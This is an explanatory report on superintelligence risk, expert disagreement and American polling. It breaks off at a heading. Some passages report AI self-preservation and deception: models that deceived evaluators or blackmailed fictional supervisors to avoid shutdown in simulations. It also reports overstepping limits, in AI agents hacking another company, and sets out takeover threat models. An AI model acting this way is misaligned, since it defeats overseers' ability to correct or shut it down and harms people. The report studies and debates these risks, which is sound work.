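# Building Public and Political Understanding of Superintelligence Risk

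## What superintelligence risk is and what it means to understand it

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Most researchers think it does not exist yet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 5.9% of the 103 researchers the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026 thought it had already arrived. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that such a system would escape human control and do damage that nobody could repair. "Extinction risk" refers to the worst case, in which everyone dies. The wider term "existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

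Some scientists, campaigners and AI company staff think the danger from superintelligence is serious and near. Others think it is speculative, or a distraction from the harm AI already causes. Both groups now address voters and legislators who have no technical training.

### The argument, and where sceptics leave it

People who worry about superintelligence usually reason in four steps, and a sceptic can get off at any of them.

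Warnings about superintelligence start from the aims of the AI companies. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns against superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field "is aiming to build superintelligent AI" and does not know how to do so safely. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level, and an AI system that can do AI research could help to build its own successor. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did.

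Many experts stop agreeing at this point. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Those answers predate the systems of 2026, but the doubt persists. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, though 22.3% thought that it already exists.

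The next claim is that training does not reliably set a system's goals. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a procedure that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers towards whatever scores well on examples and tests, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. High scores show how the system behaves in training, but not what it will pursue in situations that training never covered. A pupil who loves history and one who has learned to please the examiner can earn the same mark. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI add in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers cannot inspect the plans inside a network they have grown rather than designed. However, 37% of Field's experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives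 of their own, and one respondent wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Proponents reply that the argument requires only a system that steers persistently towards some outcome, not one with inner desires.

A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers money, computing power and influence. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it is why they expect a capable system with the wrong goals to resist correction. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. TVW reports that in controlled simulations, models have tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. A sceptic can fairly object that experimenters staged these scenarios. Among the experts Field surveyed, 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently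 advanced AI, while 35% agreed that people can always just turn off a system that behaves badly.

The last step goes from resistance to a general loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their wishes. This loss may be gradual. In Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, describes people giving AI more power as it automates more of the economy. The claim that everyone would then die requires a further assumption, which critics strongly challenge. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor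 at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answers that making such a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that a single misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the form of the claim, because a scientific claim has to be one that somebody could disprove.

Khlaaf's objection is strongest here. Proponents often decline to specify the route, arguing that nobody can predict the moves of a much cleverer opponent. That may be true, but it leaves critics with little to test. The earlier steps are easier to test, since researchers can at least examine how existing systems behave when their instructions conflict with their training.

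A person could also accept every step of the argument and still disagree about priorities. TVW reports that some sceptics think talk of doomsday draws attention from AI's immediate effects and could produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover risk is overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because people will get their information through AI.

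Because each step depends on the one before, modest differences in the probabilities people assign to them compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, ends up with about a 6% chance of disaster, while someone who gives each step 90% ends up with about 66%. This calculation is only an illustration, since disaster might come by several routes or by one that skips a step, but it helps explain how people who have read the same papers reach such different estimates.

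### How far experts disagree

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that AIs will have no goals of their own, that an off switch is enough, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety group's average deserves little weight because the group had about ten people, most of them recruited through the fellowship that also funded the survey. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

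AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives estimates from a larger group. It is the newest round of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published it in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round. The mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

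The wording of that question matters, but people tend to leave it out when they cite the result. Scher said on TVW that the median view was roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The researchers had answered a broader question, which also covered a future in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

Critics have also asked who replies to such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good reply to the charge that worried people drove the result, but it does not show that the forecasts are accurate, and Grace calls them rough estimates.

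A team at University College London (UCL) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its own survey. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on more than 4,000 researchers and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". The team ran the survey in summer 2024, according to its report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Grace objects that only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in the 2023 AI Impacts round. Both response rates are uncomfortably low. Anyone who wants to tell the public what "the experts" think should probably mention both of these large surveys.

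Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from current and former company researchers. The estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has no date, while the 70% reported from Marcus Williams of OpenAI covers three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Other studies ask about a far smaller disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where catastrophic meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematicians put the risk at 60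 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought far too little was known to give an estimate.

### How the claim reached the public

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the other signatories. The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction, estimate the probability or propose a policy. This made it easy for people with different views to sign, but newspaper readers could learn from it that eminent people were worried without learning why.

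In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the full argument to general readers, and an open Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on building it. In 2026 the subject entered the daily news after OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction.

### Five outcomes that "public understanding" runs together

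It helps to distinguish five things that campaigners and journalists often treat as a single level of public understanding. Awareness is having heard of the risk. Understanding is being able to explain how the harm is supposed to happen and what is disputed. Concern is saying, when asked, that the risk is worrying or likely. Salience is how much the issue matters to a person compared with other issues, for example when voting. Policy support is approval of a particular measure, such as requiring a licence for the largest AI systems or halting their development.

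Imagine a 58-year-old bookkeeper who has heard on the radio that AI could cause human extinction. She tells a pollster that she is very worried and that the government should slow the AI companies down. When asked how the disaster would happen, she describes robots that come to hate their makers. On election day, she votes based on her mortgage and her mother's care home. She scores high on awareness, concern and policy support, but low on understanding and salience. A politician who reads the poll will count her as a supporter but reasonably expect to gain no votes by acting on her answer.

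An AI engineer might be able to recite all four steps but reject the one about goals. He would understand the risk without being concerned about it. Understanding is different from agreement, and a campaign that assumes only those it persuades have understood will misjudge both of these people.

### Why supplying facts may not be enough

Many researchers on science communication doubt the information deficit model, which holds that people disagree with scientists because they lack facts, so more facts will bring them into line. Outreach that explains the argument and expects people to come round relies on the same assumption. A 2008 analysis by Nick Allum and colleagues, which pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries, found only a small positive link between knowing about science and thinking well of it. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012 that the Americans with the most scientific literacy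 were the most divided about climate change, along lines of cultural outlook, rather than the most worried. People also judge the messenger and interpret new facts to fit loyalties they already have.

Field's survey allows a small test of the deficit model among AI experts. Only 21% of them knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those less familiar with it were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. In line with the deficit model, Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the cause could run the other way, since people who worry about a danger tend to read up on it. Field also gave participants one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary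 magazine article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and no text had a significant effect. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Facts may still matter more on subjects where people have no settled view and no party line to follow. Whether superintelligence is one of those subjects is an empirical question.

### What each kind of evidence can show

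A poll records how a group of people answered specifically worded questions at a particular time. Polls are well suited to measuring awareness, concern and stated support. Results from a probability panel, which pollsters draw at random from the population, can represent the public with a known margin of error. Results from an opt-in panel of volunteers need more statistical correction, and more trust in that correction. Polls seldom test understanding, because researchers cannot tell from a ticked box what the respondent had in mind, and some respondents agree with whatever statement they see (acquiescence). A single poll also cannot show why people hold the opinions they do.

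A survey experiment is better for identifying causes. Researchers randomly assign people different texts, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the texts. The usual weakness is that most participants answer within minutes of reading, on a screen, and without hearing opposing arguments, so any effect may be gone in a week.

A before-and-after study questions the same people before and after a real event, such as a talk or a film, usually without a comparison group. It can show that their answers changed, but it can't easily show whether the cause was the event, that week's news or a wish to please the organisers. The audience is also seldom typical. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median listener put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50% before anyone had spoken. That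 was ten times AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023.

Campaign records, which list meetings and signatories, are the best source on what politicians do in public, which opinion polls don't measure. Campaigners generally compile these records themselves and have an incentive to remember the meetings that went well. A signature shows that a legislator was willing to be publicly associated with the cause on that date. Measuring the campaign's effect would also require knowing who would have signed without a visit and how many of the legislators visited said no.

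## What American opinion polls find, and how wording changes the answer

Polls run in 2026 by television networks, universities, newspapers and campaign groups all found that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to restrain it. But the share who think AI might destroy or endanger humanity ranged from 27% to 73%, so a campaigner and a sceptic can each quote a recent, competently run poll and give an audience opposite impressions.

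### How the same fear comes out at 27% and at 73%

The lowest figure is from a poll by the magazine The Argument, in which 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covering a list of possible consequences of AI's growth, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (reported in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a poll for Politico by Public First, a London research firm, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (reported in Blaze Media, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026).

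The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and combines respondents who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The sample size and dates are from a South Korean news report by 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers in the headline figure | Headline | Sample and date |
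|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction, one item in a list | High risk | 33% | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, October 2026 |
| Politico/Public First | The risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | 63% | 2,064 adults online, 13–15 September 2026 |
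| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% | 73% | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 |

The Argument asked people for a forecast, ABC and Politico asked them to assess the risk, and Quinnipiac asked how they felt. Imagine a retired nurse who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. She would not tell The Argument that extinction is likely, but she might well tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and she would surely tell Quinnipiac that she was at least somewhat concerned. Her answer to ABC is hard to guess, since whether a 10% chance seems low or enormous depends on whether the danger is rain or a plane crash. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. She would have agreed, and so would someone who put the chance at one in a thousand,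 because "could" covers even remote possibilities.

Pollsters also decide which answers to add together. Politico's 63% drops to 37% without the people who saw a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's 73% drops to 38% without those who were somewhat concerned. Those figures are close to ABC's 33% and not far from The Argument's 27%, so the spread shrinks from 46 points to 11. Roughly three or four in ten Americans give a strong answer when a pollster asks about the end of humanity, and another quarter to a third give a mild one.

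Mild answers such as "moderate" and "somewhat" are difficult to interpret because they are comfortable choices for people who have never thought about the matter and don't want to seem foolish or complacent. News reports can also blur the differences between answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, although only 26% had picked that answer and 17% had picked near-certain destruction.

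Even strong answers may express a general unease about AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the same answer scale to ask about AI as a whole, and 38% were very concerned, the same share who had been very concerned about human survival in September. The match could be a coincidence, since six months of news separated the two polls, but it would also occur if many people have a single level of worry about AI and report it whichever danger the pollster names. However, respondents do distinguish between risks when given a list. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing economic inequality, while extinction came last among the risks reported.

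Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same order. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or a hostile government, rather than the loss of control that most campaigners on superintelligence warn about.

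The numbers also fall when a question specifies a time period. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no period given, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. In April of that year the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% in the next fifty. None of the headline figures from 2026 comes from a question that gave a period.

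### Who the pollsters reach

Some of the spread might come from who answered. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, use a probability panel, which people cannot volunteer to join. According to the AP-NORC Center's *Survey Methodology* (2026), NORC draws households at random from a national sampling frame, so that each has a known chance of selection, and then contacts them by post, email, telephone and in person. Ipsos also recruits its KnowledgePanel at random.

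YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that reports on public attitudes to AI regulation, both use opt-in panels. The institute gets its respondents from a panel supplier called Cint. Pollsters correct such samples by weighting the answers. If a sample has too few graduates, each graduate counts for a little more. Weighting can correct for age, education or past vote, but not for differences that nobody has measured. For example, people who fill in web surveys may be more relaxed about technology than their neighbours.

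A poll's margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling, and pollsters don't all calculate it the same way. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the Statement on Superintelligence, gives ±2.2 points for 2,000 interviews. That is the figure for a simple random sample, and it doesn't include the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll gives ±2.9 points for 2,140 interviews.

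The difference in the questions is enough to account for the 40-point gap between 33% and 73%. Sampling does not explain it, because both polls used random samples taken within weeks of each other. ABC's figure comes from a random panel, and Quinnipiac's pollsters dialled random telephone numbers in March, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026).

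The sample matters more for finer comparisons. In early 2023 Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities, which used an opt-in panel and adjusted the results with a statistical model, found 70% in favour and 21% against. The polls were three months apart, and AI was in the news during that time, but a 15-point gap in support on nearly identical wording is a good reason to ignore small differences between pollsters.

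### Agreeing with a statement, and raising a worry unprompted

Some of the largest majorities in the American polls come from agree-or-disagree statements. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, while 6% disagreed. Two similar statements drew 84% and 82% agreement.

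Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, probably inflated these results, judging by the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The off-switch statement mentions no cost, and the institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism. The 84% comes from an item that combines a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a call for Congress to make sure somebody addresses it. A voter who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it has no suitable answer to choose. In the same survey, items that gave both supporters' and opponents' arguments mostly got between 55% and 71% support. Those items concern different measures, so the drop isn't a clean estimate of acquiescence. To get one, a pollster would have to show half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than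 humans before they can prove control, and count how many people agreed with that too.

A University of Wisconsin survey gives a milder example of how the choice of statement can affect a poll's result. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that 70% of adults agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, and 52% agreed that it will have valuable ones. A person can consistently believe both, but a campaigner who asked about only one would have found majority agreement whichever one they chose.

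All of these answers were prompted, because the pollster named the danger first. People answer very differently when AI is listed alongside other dangers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. About 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the nearest recent equivalent, found that 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence" in August 2025, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

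YouGov let people choose up to three causes, and respondents chose about two each on average, so AI received about 8% of all the choices. That looks like an increase from 4%, but not a fourfold one, and the comparison is uncertain because the polls used different lists and panels. The YouGov poll also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, so it doesn't measure their effect.

Even fewer voters treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, leaving only about 2% who thought extinction likely and also named AI. Based on these rounded figures, about 7% of people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to how people rank AI as a political issue.

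These voters may be resigned, rather than indifferent as the magazine's headline ("don't care") suggests. The Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, carried by Boston 25 News, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He brought up the film *Terminator*, and then said that there was nothing he could do to control where AI goes. Rethink Priorities saw a similar gap between people's opinions and their daily worries in 2023. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, though 46% of respondents to a YouGov poll shortly before had said they were concerned that AI might end the human race.

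Open questions get closer to what people have on their minds. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI, and the firm transcribed and sorted them. One weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide which category a rambling answer belongs to. But unlike tick-box questions, it can show whether people bring up extinction unprompted and what they think would cause it.

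### What people would do about it

Support for action depends heavily on what else the pollster offers respondents. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. For the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 2,000 adults read short definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI before answering. Quinnipiac let respondents choose among four speeds of development, and the Egyptian news outlet El Balad gives the full set of answers in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

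| Proposal | Alternative on offer | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause AI development | Continue without a pause | 48% | 31% | Politico/Public First, September 2026 |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the present pace or speed up | 30% | 66% chose another speed | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Oppose the proposal | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress, September 2026 |
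| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| The same ban | Mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | Disagree | 86% | 6% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Several, including the fastest possible development | 64% | 5% for the fastest | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 |

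The AI Policy Institute's pair of questions about a ban is the most instructive result in the table. The survey described the ban to the same people in almost the same words both times. They preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concludes that the 63% were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition. That is a reasonable inference, but the guardrails option was also worded very attractively. Under it, companies would have to build in protections, including ones that prevent AI from evading human control. Experts dispute whether anyone knows how to build such protections. Respondents who took that wording at face value had little reason to want a ban, and might have chosen differently if they had first heard that the problem is unsolved.

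Offering a middle option also lowers support for a pause. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47% chose that and 30% wanted to stop. CBS and YouGov likewise found that people would rather slow AI than stop it, partly because most expect it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. It seems that many Americans who support a pause would accept a slowdown instead.

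Data for Progress's 68% is harder to interpret because the proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent prohibition, and nobody can tell how many voters wanted only one of them. The definition of the banned systems also matters. Common Dreams describes them as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, and few people will oppose a ban on systems described that way.

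The Future of Life Institute's 64% also combines people who would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never allow it. The institute reported the two groups separately for what it calls expert-level AI, where 40% would wait for proof and 17% wanted it never to happen. If the proportions are roughly similar for superhuman AI, most of the 64% want proof of safety first, and they might drop their objection once a body they trusted declared that safety had been proven. The survey also found that two-thirds expect significant harm from advanced AI developed "without proper safeguards", but this result is not very informative because the quoted phrase practically implies harm.

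Wording may not cause all the differences that pollsters attribute to it. In 2023 YouGov found 58 to 61% support for a pause on some AI research across three versions of its question. Rethink Priorities found 51% and suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason. It wrote that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause, while one YouGov version mentioned more than a thousand, and it included the opposing view. But one YouGov version also included a statement of opposition, and support was still 60%. The difference between the panels could explain as much of the gap as the difference in wording.

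Two polls from the same year suggest more clearly that the way AI is described affects the answer. Monmouth's poll introduced AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of adults expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities, which did not use that phrase, found 48%. It also offered more finely graded answers, so the description doesn't explain the whole 39-point gap, but it could explain much of it.

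### What happens when the question mentions China

Politicians who oppose a slowdown, including President Trump, argue that it would benefit China. In the CBS poll, most respondents said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down. The United States can do both only if China slows down too.

Americans rate human control of AI highest when pollsters ask about each priority separately. About 80% told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% called it important to keep competing with China. The two results on China may be closer than they look, because Quinnipiac counts "somewhat important" answers in at least some of its totals and AP-NORC's figure excludes them.

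A forced choice should be a better test. According to 최, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of innovation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which about 80% of registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and about 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The 2025 Axios Harris poll offered a similar choice without mentioning China, and respondents favored caution by 77% to 23%, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The two polls used different samples and wording, but there is no sign that mentioning China reduced support for caution.

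Mentioning China had more influence in the AI Policy Institute's survey, and the direction of the effect depended on whether China was used as an argument for or against the policy. When the survey presented export controls as a way of keeping AI from China and Russia, 64% were in favour and 16% against, with support highest among Republicans, at 72%. When it proposed shared international safety standards but included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions, 55% were in favour and 26% against, and Republicans were in favour by 49% to 33%. None of these questions asked directly whether the United States should slow down even if China does not, the choice that opponents of a slowdown say the country faces.

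### Whether polls paid for by advocates differ

On general attitudes to AI, there is little sign that campaign groups' polls exaggerate public worry, even though the groups choose their own questions. The AI Policy Institute, one such group, found 56% of likely voters more concerned than excited about AI. ABC and its partners found 57% calling AI bad for society, and Quinnipiac found 53% expecting more harm than good in their daily lives. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which polls a probability panel, found a lower share, 42%, expecting a negative impact on the country over ten years, but it also offered "equal" as an answer, which 32% chose.

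The same holds for the speed of development. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In 2026 an AP-NORC poll, with no campaign group involved, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The largest majority for regulation was in a university poll by Quinnipiac, where 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, and the AI Policy Institute found 78% support for mandatory guardrails.

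Some advocates' polls report higher support for pauses and bans than other polls do, but the pattern is not consistent. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and Data for Progress found 68% for its combined proposal, while Politico found 48% for a pause. But YouGov found nearly as much support in 2023, at around 60%, and the AI Policy Institute found only 21% for a ban when the alternative was guardrails, which is lower than any media poll's figure. No two of these organisations asked the same question in the same month, so nobody can separate the sponsor's influence from the effect of the wording. The cleanest test would be for a campaign group and a newspaper to commission the same question in the same week.

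Sponsors have more latitude in what they ask and how they describe the results. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the published wording does not support this. The question comparing guardrails, a ban and no regulation gives no argument against any of the three. The option that lost most heavily would place no additional rules on AI producers and hold users solely responsible for illegal use, which is more extreme than what many opponents of new AI laws want. To its credit, the institute published every question in full, so anyone can check the wording.

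### Differences by party and age

Democrats are usually more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies widely with the question. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. The gap was about half as wide for extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans considered a high risk. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote and found that 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause, while 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

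Other gaps are small. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans favoured its proposal, and in the Wisconsin survey of October 2025 the parties were within two points of each other on how risky AI is for society. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and names export controls, at 11 points, as the widest gap in its study. But its own tables show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation. The five-point gap on the off switch, which the institute features, comes from an agree-or-disagree statement, a format that draws nearly everyone to the same answer and so leaves little room for the parties to differ.

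Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI among the most likely causes of extinction, reversing the party gap on other questions. The figures were 18% and 12% in YouGov's 2025 poll, and 6% and 3% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. This is probably because 56% of Democrats chose climate change in 2025, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer of their three choices for other causes.

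Pointer reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trust the Republicans and 39% trust neither. Many voters may therefore have no party line to follow. However, the 22-point partisan gap on speed suggests that one is forming on that question, and the president has publicly taken a side on it.

The polls disagree about whether concern about AI rises or falls with age. The AI Policy Institute found that it rises, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 called AI highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those over 65. In YouGov's poll, 21% of the youngest respondents and 11% of the oldest named AI as a cause of extinction. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted AI companies to take their time, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Fox found voters under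 30 more inclined to caution than voters over 65, and CBS found no close connection with age.

The question format explains some of this. The AI Policy Institute asked people to place themselves on a single scale from excited to concerned, and young adults are more often excited. The Wisconsin researchers asked about risks and benefits separately and found that people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to expect large benefits but also saw more risk than older people did, a combination that a single scale hides. The format does not explain why the institute's youngest voters were also less likely to support an off switch (74%, against 86% of all voters), because excitement was not one of the choices in that question.

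The two polls that used random panels both found younger adults more negative about AI than older adults. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. These polls are the most recent and have the best samples, so they are the ones to rely on for 2026. Neither question was about extinction, however, and adults under 30 who think AI is bad for society may be thinking mostly of the job market.

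## Whether warnings and incidents changed opinion and votes

Between July and September 2026, one AI company's software broke into another company, insiders warned in public that AI might kill everyone, and the head of a leading laboratory asked for a slowdown. Polls that asked the same question before and after these events provide a weak natural experiment on whether such news changes minds. The news reached the whole country at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and voters were also hearing about electricity bills, jobs and an election.

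### What the public heard

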